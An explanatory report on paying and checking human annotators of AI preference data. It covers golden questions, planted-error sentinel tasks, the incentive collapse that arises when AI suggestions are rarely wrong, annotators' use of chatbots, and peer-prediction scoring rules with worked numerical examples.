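Liu, Cai and colleagues then compared their golden questions with the usual survey tool, instructed attention checks, which are questions that include an instruction to pick a particular option. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and put 45 in each group. Each person picked the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

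Two of the nine questions were checks, chosen because a reward model assigned more than 99.99% probability to one answer. One group saw them as ordinary comparisons. The other group saw the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which response to select. Both groups got a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both checks right. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers used accuracy on them to measure how careful people were.

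| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated careful from careless annotators better, by about 4 points, but this is weak evidence. With seven questions each, one answer changes a person's accuracy by 14 points. Chance alone would typically shift the comparison by about 5 points if the groups that passed and failed were the same size, and by more if they weren't. The paper gives no significance test.

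The instructed checks also had a flaw that may have favored the golden questions. Each check added a line telling people which response to select, and the researchers chose that response at random. In one case, the task was to pick the safer answer, but the line told people to pick one with advice on humiliating an ex-partner online. Someone who read carefully and stuck to the task would have failed the check.

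The experiment also didn't test whether the bonus made anyone more careful, since both groups were offered the same bonus. Testing that would require a third group with flat pay. The result does tentatively support the second criterion, that a check works better when people can't recognise it.

### When careful people disagree

The main objection to golden questions is that they may punish honest dissent. One of the seven ordinary questions on Prolific asked about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One answer was that there were no legal ways, while the other mentioned public-domain works and fair dealing. A careful person could defend either choice. If this had been a golden question, an annotator who made the wrong one of these defensible choices would have lost her bonus.

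Liu, Cai and colleagues answer with their first criterion, which is to use only questions on which nearly everyone agrees. They leave controversial questions out of the test because they accept that correct answers to them are very hard to define.

A high certainty score on golden questions protects careful annotators less than it seems to. Suppose 95% of careful annotators agree on each of 20 golden questions, and the pass mark is 17. If each annotator independently has a 5% chance of dissenting on each question, about 1.6% of them fail. If instead the same 5% of annotators dissent every time, because all 20 questions touch a value they don't share, that whole 5% fails. The certainty score is the same in both cases. A company could tell them apart by checking whether people who miss one golden question tend to miss the same others, and by asking a few of them why.

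The second criterion makes the problem worse. Disguising the golden questions stops a lazy annotator from making an effort only on those, but it also means that an honest dissenter who wants the bonus has a reason to give the conventional answer to every question. If she does, her ordinary labels misreport her views too.

Liu, Wang and colleagues repeat questions and compare an annotator's answers with the same annotator's earlier answers, rather than with an expert's. This never penalises people for holding a minority view, but it does penalise people who are undecided, and it misses people who apply a lazy rule consistently. Golden questions have roughly the opposite faults, so a company could use them for facts or the written instructions, where dissent is an error, and use repeated questions to learn people's tastes. The pass mark for repeated questions would have to be lenient enough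 for someone who is honestly torn.

### Judging users whom nobody pays

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their own users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to her question and asks which she prefers. Users know better than hired annotators what they wanted from their questions, but they have no reason to choose carefully. The company doesn't control what they ask, so it can't insert golden questions or make them answer twice.

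Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from different models, one known to be better. If attentive users prefer the better model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness θ will pick it with probability

½ + θ(μ − ½).

Suppose μ is 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user should pick the better model about 37 times, and a user with θ = 0.2 about 27 times. The company doesn't need to look at the questions or the responses.

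In practice the company has to estimate how attentive the whole population is while it judges each user. Cai and Li do this with expectation-maximisation, a standard method that starts from a guess about how attentiveness is distributed among users. It estimates each user's attentiveness from her choices, uses those estimates to revise the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle. The company then drops the least attentive users and trains on the rest.

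The method needs outside information about μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 picks the better model 60% of the time, and so does a user with θ = 0.2 when μ = 1, so the choices alone can't distinguish them. For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

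A test of the idea used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and a reward model supplied the choices of an attentive user. A language model was then trained on the results and measured by how often it beat its untrained version.

| μ | Trained on all users | Least attentive 20% dropped | Dropped using true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
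| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were equally good, the filter didn't help, as the formula predicts. When one was clearly better, the filter recovered more than half of the possible improvement. A very large gap can be a problem, though, because earlier research found that comparisons with a very poor alternative can hinder this kind of training.

The simulated users behaved as the formula assumes and all shared the tastes of one reward model, so the test could not show what happens when attentive people disagree. A user who honestly prefers the weaker model's shorter responses would look inattentive, and the company would discard her labels. Someone who asks only easy questions that both models answer equally well would also look inattentive, because her μ is close to ½. Cai and Li suggest grouping users, or taking the content of their questions into account, so that μ can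 differ between groups. That would help the user with easy questions, but it would help the user with unusual tastes only if the company had other evidence that she was paying attention, such as how long she read before clicking.

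## What happens to pay for accuracy when annotators have AI help?

The pay schemes so far assume that an annotator who skips the reading has to guess. Many annotators can now copy an AI system's answer instead. Labelling platforms often show them a suggested answer to confirm or correct, and anyone can open a chatbot in another tab. If the AI system is right 99% of the time, so is an annotator who copies it without reading.

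### Why catching rare errors costs so much

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep an overseer attentive rises sharply as the AI system improves, because she has to keep reviewing output that is almost always correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version, which they call incentive collapse, in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

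In their model, the AI suggestion is wrong with probability p. The annotator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of c(e) to her. If the suggestion is wrong, she notices and corrects it with probability q(e), and otherwise she submits it. Her answer is therefore right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Suppose q(e) = e, effort costs the annotator e²/2 dollars, and the company pays R dollars for each right answer. Going from no effort to full effort raises her chance of earning R by p, the AI system's error rate, so her best effort is e = Rp. If the AI system is wrong on 1% of tasks and the company wants an effort of 0.5, R has to be $50. The company would pay that on 99.5% of tasks, for effort that costs her 12.5 cents per task. The required payment would be $5 at an error rate of 10% and $500 at 0.1%.

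In principle, fines could remove most of this expense. The company could pay the annotator about 38 cents for a right answer and charge her $49.62 for a wrong one, which gives the same incentive and just covers the cost of her effort. The model assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. That seems realistic, since few people would risk $50 on a task that pays 38 cents.

There is some evidence that people put in less effort when an AI system seems reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), they did so when they saw confident AI predictions. The paper's best policy let the AI system decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. An annotator who sees only uncertain cases has more errors to find. If 20% of the AI system's suggestions in those cases were wrong, a reward of $2.50 would sustain the same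 effort of 0.5. But nobody would then look for errors in the cases the AI system decided.

### Two theorems about paying for accuracy

The first theorem applies when pay is linear, such as a fixed amount per right answer, and the annotator cares only about her average pay. Sustaining a given level of effort then requires an expected payment of at least C/p per task, where C depends on that level.

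The second covers any rule that depends only on which answers are right and pays more for more right answers. The annotator may also dislike risk. If μ(w) is what w dollars are worth to her, the expected payment must be at least

μ⁻¹(C·ln(1/p)).

This minimum also grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, but much more slowly. For an annotator who doesn't mind risk, it is about $1.15 in the example at an error rate of 1% and $2.30 at 0.01%.

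The proof of this second result requires a single pay rule to sustain the effort at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate p can do better by fitting the rule to it. Suppose it pays $82 for a batch of 100 tasks if every answer is right, and nothing otherwise. At an error rate of 1%, the annotator again chooses an effort of 0.5, and the expected payment is only about 50 cents per task. It stays near 50 cents as p falls, as long as the batch grows in proportion to 1/p. But the company has to check every answer, and an annotator who puts in the effort of 0.5 it wants still has a 39% chance of earning nothing.

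The second theorem applies to ordinary golden questions because they reward right answers on a subset of tasks. If the AI system is wrong on 1% of them too, an annotator who copies its answers has an 82% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right.

This also applies to paying annotators for agreeing with one another, if their answers are independent. Suppose there are two possible answers and a colleague is right 99.5% of the time. An annotator who copies the AI will agree with the colleague on 98.5% of tasks, and one who does perfect work will agree on 99.5%. In practice, this payment may discourage corrections, because if the colleague copies the same AI system, an annotator who corrects one of its errors will disagree with the colleague.

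### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant a wrong suggestion on a small share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, where it already knows the right answer. The annotator earns a bonus b for each sentinel task she gets right, so in the example her optimal effort is e = ρb, whatever the AI system's own error rate. With errors planted on 5% of tasks and a bonus of $10, her effort is again 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per task.

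The table compares ways to sustain that effort when the AI system's own error rate is 1%.

| What the company pays for | Reward | Expected pay per task | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | $50 | $49.75 | Every answer |
| A batch of 100 with no mistakes | $82 | $0.50 | Every answer |
| Each real AI error she corrects | $50 | $0.25 | Every answer |
| Each planted error she corrects | $10 | $0.25 | Planted tasks only |

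Rewarding annotators for correcting real errors would cost no more in pay than planting errors. Neither theorem applies to it, because the payment depends on whether the AI system was wrong as well as on whether the annotator was right. The saving in pay therefore comes from not rewarding annotators when the AI system was right. The main advantage of planting errors is that the company doesn't have to check about 100 ordinary tasks to find each real error.

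A company can make sentinel tasks in two ways. It can alter a suggestion before the annotator sees it, for example by moving a box that marks an object in an image. This is easy to do in bulk, but the alteration has to resemble a natural mistake. Or it can reuse past AI errors that people have corrected, which look natural because they are real but are limited in supply. If the company doesn't control the AI system, it can add tasks that the system is known to get wrong, but this makes the set less representative.

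Planting more errors makes annotators work harder, but it also wastes more of their work, since the company already knows those answers. Yin and colleagues work out the best balance for a company that wants to estimate an average from the labels. With a fixed fee of $1 per task, a bonus of $10 and sentinel tasks that cost almost nothing to make, the company should plant errors on about 9% of tasks.

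They tested the method on data from a Pew survey about how Americans viewed the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election. Estimating approval with a given precision cost roughly 80% less than with methods that paid for an effort of 0.8 without planting errors. On a protein dataset, the saving was about 70%. But the annotators were simulated and chose their effort by the formula above, so these savings are predictions of the model, not evidence of how people would respond. In one robustness test, the simulated annotators put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the company expected, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives.

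### How annotators could defeat planted errors

The model assumes that an annotator changes a suggestion only after finding an error in it. But when there are only two possible answers, she could reject every suggestion without reading it. She would collect the bonus on every planted error, earning 50 cents per task, while an honest annotator would earn 12.5 cents after the cost of her effort. To prevent this, the company could add an equal number of golden questions with correct suggestions and deduct $10 each time she changes one. Rejecting everything would then earn her nothing on average.

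Like golden questions, planted errors work less well if the annotator learns to recognise them. Her effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If half of the planted errors are obvious at a glance, only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks contain one, so her effort on the remaining tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.26. Yin and colleagues reply that spotting a realistic error usually requires the checking that the company wants. This is most convincing for tasks such as proofreading, where finding a mistake is harder than fixing it.

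The annotator's own chatbot is a more serious threat, because the company can plant errors in the suggestions it shows her but not in the answers she gets elsewhere. If her chatbot solves 99% of the sentinel tasks, she can paste in each task and earn about 49.5 cents without reading anything. The company gets a second AI opinion, which it could have bought more cheaply. The company could restrict sentinel tasks to questions that popular chatbots get wrong, but these become harder to find as chatbots improve, so much of the original problem returns.

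For many preference tasks, the company can't plant an error. If an annotator has to say which of two poems she likes better, no suggestion is wrong. Planting errors in factual questions may not make her read the poems just as carefully, because she can easily tell a question about a medicine dose from one about a poem. Sentinel tasks, like golden questions, therefore suit facts and written instructions better than tastes.

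### How often do people hand their work to AI?

The best recent measurements come from online surveys. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted outside text, or who pasted at least once per open-ended question. In the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

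Those figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. Some people may paste in answers they wrote themselves in another program. Others may send a chatbot a screenshot and retype part of its reply, which the method would miss. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. The platform already had a poor reputation, so its rate is weak evidence about annotators in general.

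Whether people admit to using AI depends on how researchers ask. None of the 150 Prolific participants in the drone study said they had used AI in that survey. But when other researchers asked around 800 Prolific users about their habits, about a quarter said they sometimes used AI for open-ended questions and just under 10% said they did so very frequently, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI use in up to 45% of submissions. Xu and Malkin caution that this figure is based on copying and pasting, which can't confirm AI use.

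Fully automated participants seem much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint covering 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, found that automated respondents made up 11–16% of the Mechanical Turk samples and at most 1% of the others. Most behaved more like older survey bots than modern AI systems. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI systems can pass as survey takers, objects that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not shared the detector.

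*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. This counts researchers who noticed at least one case, so the figure doesn't measure what share of answers AI wrote.

Paid AI trainers are closer to the annotators in this report's examples, but the evidence about them is anecdotal. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their training work. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one worker said that people used AI "all the time", and some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Another contractor, who had worked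 for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. None of these accounts gives a rate for such behavior, and workers who talk to journalists may not be typical.

Most of this evidence also concerns written answers. Choosing between two responses takes less work than writing a paragraph, so annotators may have less reason to ask a chatbot. But if they do ask one, it is harder to detect, because a choice has none of the repetitive phrasing or heavy use of dashes that reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for.

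### Bans, and a way to score around the chatbot

Simple bans have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them as likely AI users, compared with four of 50 without the request, a difference small enough to be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave unrelated or one-word answers. The common check for people who finish too quickly would not have helped in this study, because the participants they suspected of using AI typically took longer than the others.

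Undetected AI use matters most when the developer wants people's own opinions. When participants were asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11.1% of those suspected of using AI wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a developer who trained on the combined answers would underestimate how many people wanted deletion.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that works on labels chosen with a click and doesn't require known correct answers. The company asks a popular chatbot to label the same tasks and measures whether annotators agree with one another more than the chatbot's labels can explain. Someone who only copies that chatbot should score close to zero. In tests on two datasets of subjective labels, this additional agreement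 was higher among people than among copies of the same chatbot, but the copies still showed some. The method can therefore expose annotators who copy answers or click at random on part of their work, but not every way of combining a chatbot's answer with one's own. It is also less reliable if annotators use a different chatbot from the company's.

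## How can honest answers be rewarded when nobody can check them?

Golden questions and planted errors work only if the company already knows some right answers. For many judgements, such as which of two poems is better, it knows none. It can still use peer prediction, which pays annotators according to how their answers compare with one another's. Peer prediction grew out of a method for paying forecasters, whose answers somebody can eventually check.

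### Paying for a forecast

Suppose a company asks Maya how likely her city is to adopt a rent cap this year, and she believes the chance is 70%. A natural rule would pay her q dollars if the city adopts the cap and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't, where q is the probability she states. Her average pay would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so she would earn the most on average by claiming to be certain.

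A scoring rule pays for a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the probability she actually believes gives her the highest average payment, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so Maya's average score is

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7. Stating 70% gives her −0.61 on average, while 90% gives −0.76 and 50% gives −0.69. The company can turn the scores into reasonable wages by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant, and honesty will still be best. But a person who states 0% for something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

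Proper scoring rules also reward research. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) shows that more information never lowers a forecaster's average score. Suppose Maya would say 50% without research, and research would move her to either 90% or 10%. Her average score would rise from −0.69 to −0.33. If the research takes a dollar's worth of her time, paying her $3 per point is enough to make it worthwhile.

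### Another annotator in place of the truth

No later event will show which of two answers about rent caps is better. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses another annotator's report as the event to be predicted. One annotator, Maya, reports only which answer she prefers. The company uses her report to forecast what a second annotator, Tom, will report, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule once he reports.

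Suppose that when Maya and Tom both read carefully, they both prefer A with probability 0.4, both prefer B with probability 0.3, and disagree with probability 0.3, split evenly between the two ways of disagreeing. Each then prefers A 55% of the time. When Maya prefers A, Tom does too with probability 0.4/0.55, or about 73%. When she prefers B, he does too with probability 0.3/0.45, or about 67%.

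If Maya prefers A and says so, the company forecasts a 73% chance that Tom will choose A, which matches her own belief. Her average score under the logarithmic rule is then −0.59. If she says B instead, the company forecasts only a 33% chance that he will choose A, and her average score is −0.91. When she prefers B, she averages −0.64 if she is honest and −0.97 if she lies. Honesty is an equilibrium because it is best for each of them if the other is honest.

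There is also an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives answers unrelated to the question and nobody gains by being the only one to change. If Tom always says A, Maya does best by always saying A too, and each scores −0.32 every time. Honesty would give them only −0.61 on average, and they would have to read the answers.

The company also has to know the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 before it can pay anybody. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have seen this as a major obstacle to using the method.

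Paying for plain agreement, known as output agreement, doesn't require these numbers. If the company pays $1 for each match, Maya and Tom earn 70 cents per task by being honest, but they earn the full dollar if both always say A. Honesty is an equilibrium only if each annotator thinks the other is more likely than not to share her answer, a condition that *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) calls strong diagonalization. It holds in this example, where the probabilities are 73% and 67%. It fails for somebody who prefers B but expects only 30% of other people to agree, because she'll match more often by saying A. According to *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), no rule that asks people only for their answers can make honesty the most profitable choice in every case.

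### Answers that are more common than expected

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduces a scoring method that doesn't favour the majority. People give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and an answer scores highly if it is more common than the group predicted.

This can reward people who know they are in a minority. Suppose people who prefer B expect 30% of the others to prefer it, while people who prefer A expect only 10% to prefer B. Somebody who prefers B expects it to get 30% of the answers and the average prediction for it to be about 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%. She expects B to be nearly twice as common as predicted and A to be less common than predicted, so she should say B. Somebody who prefers A expects it to get 90% of the answers against an average prediction of 88%, so she should say A.

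The same idea can find the right answer when most people are wrong. Lu and colleagues describe a well-known example in which people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can also guess that most others will get it wrong, so "no" is more common than the group predicts.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that Prelec's original method needs an infinite number of respondents to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium. Later versions work with small groups, but they still ask every annotator a second question, which would be a burden over thousands of comparisons.

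### Using many tasks

If Maya and Tom work on many similar tasks, the company can learn how often they would agree by chance, without asking them for predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, give a simple version for N tasks, where mᵢ is Maya's answer to task i and tⱼ is Tom's answer to task j:

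score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[mᵢ = tᵢ] − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ 1[mᵢ = tⱼ].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The first term is how often the annotators agree on the same task. The second is how often Maya's answer to one task matches Tom's answer to a different task, which can happen only by coincidence or because both favour the same answer in general.

In the example, honest annotators agree 70% of the time when they label the same task. When they label different tasks, their answers match 50.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505).

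| What they do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Tom is honest, Maya always says A | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0 |
| Tom is honest, Maya reverses every answer | 0.300 | 0.495 | −0.195 |

Always saying A now earns nothing. Maya's score also rises as she reads more carefully. If Tom is honest, her average score is 0.195(a − b), where a is how often she says A when careful reading would lead her to prefer A, and b is how often she says A when careful reading would lead her to prefer B. If she reads half the tasks and tosses a coin for the rest, a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, so she earns half the full score.

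The rule also removes the pressure to join the majority in the example with 30% and 10%. Those beliefs imply that 12.5% of people prefer B overall. Someone who prefers B can expect 0.30 − 0.125 = 0.175 for saying so, and 0.70 − 0.875 = −0.175 for saying A.

Kong and colleagues explain that such scores estimate the mutual information between two people's reports, which is how much you can learn about one report from the other. To measure it, we compare how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated. Maya and Tom both say A with probability 0.4 and both say B with probability 0.3. If their answers were unrelated, these probabilities would be 0.3025 and 0.2025. The two differences add up to 0.195.

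Lying can't increase the mutual information between Maya's reports and Tom's. If she changes her answers without learning more about the task, she can only preserve or reduce it. She preserves it fully if both of them swap the labels every time, calling A "B" and B "A". Swapping labels pays as much as honesty, and no rule can pay less for it unless the company knows something about the answers in advance. However, Maya and Tom seem unlikely to both swap labels by accident.

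The guarantee holds only if the tasks look alike before anyone reads them and each annotator sees them in her own random order. Otherwise, annotators could, for example, answer A on the first half of the tasks and B on the rest. Their answers would then match more often on the same task than across tasks, even if nobody had read the tasks.

### Paying for comparisons

Comparisons between several answers to one prompt don't meet this condition, because they are connected. If people prefer C to B and B to A, they will probably prefer C to A. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection to set the payment.

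Suppose Maya compares B with A, Tom compares C with A, and Priya compares C with B. If Maya prefers B, she has some evidence that B is good and A is poor. She should therefore expect C to do better in Tom's comparison, where it faces A, than in Priya's, where it faces B. Write each person's report s as +1 if she prefers the first answer named and −1 if she prefers the second. Maya receives

s(Maya) × s(Tom) − s(Maya) × s(Priya).

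This is a bonus for matching Tom and a penalty for matching Priya. She gets 2 if she matches only Tom, −2 if she matches only Priya, and 0 otherwise. The company can add 2 to every payment to avoid fines. (Chen and colleagues suggest adding 1, but that would still leave some payments at −1.)

Suppose the three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, nobody knows beforehand which answer has which reward, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If Maya prefers B, she should expect Tom to choose C about 58% of the time and Priya to choose C about 42% of the time. Honestly reporting B gives her about 2 × (0.58 − 0.42), or 0.33, on average, while reporting A gives her −0.33. If Tom and Priya both toss coins, or both always pick the first answer, she gets 0 on average whatever she reports.

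The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people choose B over A more than half the time, and C over B more than half the time, they choose C over A more often than they make either of those choices. The Bradley–Terry model has this property, so developers who fit ordinary reward models already assume it. Chen and colleagues also assume that all annotators have similar tastes and no reason, before reading, to expect one answer to be better than another.

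Under these assumptions, they prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses every answer. They also prove that the payment rule is essentially unique. Any rule that makes honesty strictly best whenever Maya is more likely to match Tom than Priya, whichever answer she prefers, must be a scaled version of this one, plus an amount that doesn't depend on her report. The company needs at most six times as many comparisons as it would otherwise collect, because each comparison needs two suitable partners.

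Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. They calculated what each person would have earned over 100 random sets of three items. More than 75% of people would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. But nobody was paid, so the test can't show whether the rule makes people more honest. They also picked people with similar backgrounds to avoid large violations of transitivity. Even in this group, nearly a quarter would have earned nothing or lost money by being honest. In an appendix, they report that the rule also worked in less uniform groups.

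The model above leaves out the effort of reading. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed Acyclic Peer Agreement, a mechanism for RLHF that treats both effort and honesty as choices the annotator makes. Roughly, they want to keep annotators from settling into answering without information (uninformed equilibrium incompatibility), make honesty in each annotator's interest if she expects it from the others (ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility), and reward effort (effort competitiveness). They write in the abstract that they "hope to prove" all three properties, so this is still a research plan.

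### Scoring written answers

Annotators sometimes write explanations as well as clicking. To apply the rule from Miller and colleagues to these explanations, the company would need to know how likely Tom is to write any particular paragraph, given Maya's. Lu and colleagues get this probability from a language model, which already estimates how likely each next piece of text is.

They tested the idea on reviews of scientific papers. A language model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that reviewers don't earn points for similar phrasing. A second model then reads Maya's review and calculates the probability of Tom's. Maya's score is the logarithm of that probability. If she and Tom both noticed a gap in a proof, her review makes his more probable, which raises her score.

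A vague review that repeats the paper's abstract would also make Tom's review a little more predictable. Another version of the rule therefore gives the model the abstract as well as Maya's review. Repeating the abstract then doesn't improve the prediction, so she earns points only for what she found in the rest of the paper.

Lu and colleagues took reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, before AI-written reviews were common, and replaced some of them with reviews by GPT-4. Over 500 comparisons, the average score fell by 2.9 points under the basic rule and by 5.4 points when the scoring model also saw the abstract. Both drops were statistically significant. Using reviews by the weaker GPT-3.5 instead produced larger drops of about 10 and 9 points, respectively.

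The changes in score varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 20 points under the basic rule and 15 with the abstract. Assuming a bell curve, which the changes roughly followed, GPT-4's review would have outscored the human one about 44% of the time under the basic rule and 36% of the time with the abstract. A reviewer's pay for a single review would therefore depend largely on luck. The AI reviewers also date from 2023, so the test is weak evidence about newer systems. Lu and colleagues add that they have not studied people who deliberately try to manipulate the score, and their guarantee of honesty depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

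### Experts who know too much

In the ESP Game, an online image-labelling game, two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner may not know the species. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) proves that when people are paid for agreeing, there is always an equilibrium in which they give the best answer they can from common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, what everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

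They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than this without assumptions about what the participants know, at least in the sense of making a more specific answer strictly best. Suppose only Maya can tell whether a study cited in an answer is fake. The other annotators will give the same reports either way. Her pay depends only on her report and theirs, so whatever report pays best when the study is real also pays best when it is fake. The company therefore can't make the honest report strictly best for her in both cases.

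One of their numerical examples shows how honesty can break down. In a version with annotators, an answer is accurate with probability 0.40, has a subtle error with probability 0.35, and has an obvious error with probability 0.25. Maya notices every error but can't tell whether a novice would notice it. Tom, a novice, notices only obvious errors. The company asks each of them whether the answer has an error and pays them if they give the same reply.

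When Maya sees an error, there is a 58% chance that it is subtle and Tom will call the answer accurate, so she calls it accurate too. Tom can work this out, so he also says "accurate" even when he sees an obvious error. In a quarter of all cases, both know that the answer is wrong but report that it is right.

The many-task rule would fix this example. Tom reports an error 25% of the time overall, but 42% of the time when Maya has seen one, so reporting it earns her 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17 on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the many-task rule assumes that the tasks are similar and that Tom's reports are connected to what Maya sees. If Tom noticed no errors, Maya would earn nothing for finding them.

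### Cheap cues

Gao and colleagues found a problem that also affects the more sophisticated rules. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Every student can see how long an essay is without reading it. If they all grade by length, their grades will match on the same essay and differ across essays, which is the pattern the many-task rule rewards.

Suppose the annotators in the earlier example all choose the longer answer, which is A half the time and B half the time. They always agree on the same task, and their answers to different tasks match half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They scored only 0.195 by reading carefully and answering honestly. If one annotator starts reading carefully and her preferences are unrelated to length, her score falls to 0. The rule for comparisons has the same weakness, because rankings by length are always transitive. In the example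 with three answers, always choosing the longer one would earn about 0.67 per comparison, twice as much as answering honestly.

Graders may generally agree more when they rely on easy cues than when they use good judgement. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, graders who judge an essay's quality are right 70% of the time, those who judge its writing are right 90%, and everyone can measure its length. Pairs of graders would agree 58% of the time on quality, 82% on writing and 100% on length. The many-task rule subtracts the 50% agreement expected by chance, so it would pay 0.08 for quality, 0.32 for writing and 0.50 for length, rewarding the least useful judgement most.

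Gao and colleagues prove that every mechanism that relies only on people's reports, and doesn't require the company to know in advance how those reports are related, has this problem in some setting. If a cue that takes little effort to check follows exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgements, the company would see the same kind of reports and make the same payments in either case. Annotators would save the effort of reading by using the cue, so they would all prefer the equilibrium in which everyone uses it. The cue could even be an arbitrary rule they agree on, such as picking the first answer whenever the prompt has an even number of letters.

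The theorem shows that such settings exist, but not how often people would coordinate in this way. According to Gao and colleagues, by 2016 people had reported honestly in some experiments but coordinated on uninformative answers in another.

### Is it better just to check a few answers?

Gao and colleagues then consider a company that can have a trusted person evaluate a few items. The company pays annotators for agreeing with her on those items, and for the rest it either uses peer prediction or pays a flat amount. They prove that flat pay requires no more checks than any peer prediction mechanism they examined that doesn't need advance knowledge of the probabilities. They also prove that flat pay makes honesty best for each annotator whatever the others do, which is a stronger guarantee than those mechanisms give.

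Suppose careful reading costs an annotator 10 cents per task. When the company checks a task, a careful annotator earns $1 more on average than one who just picks the longer answer. If unchecked tasks pay a flat rate, the company has to check 10% of all tasks for the extra pay to cover the cost of careful reading.

Now suppose the company pays for unchecked tasks under the many-task rule, at $1 per point. Annotators earn 50 cents on each unchecked task if they all choose the longer answer, and 19.5 cents if they are all honest. The company has to check about 31% of tasks before the whole group does better by being honest, and 40% before a single annotator gains by reading while the others still choose the longer answer. The checks have to make up for what that annotator loses by disagreeing with the group, as well as for the effort of reading.

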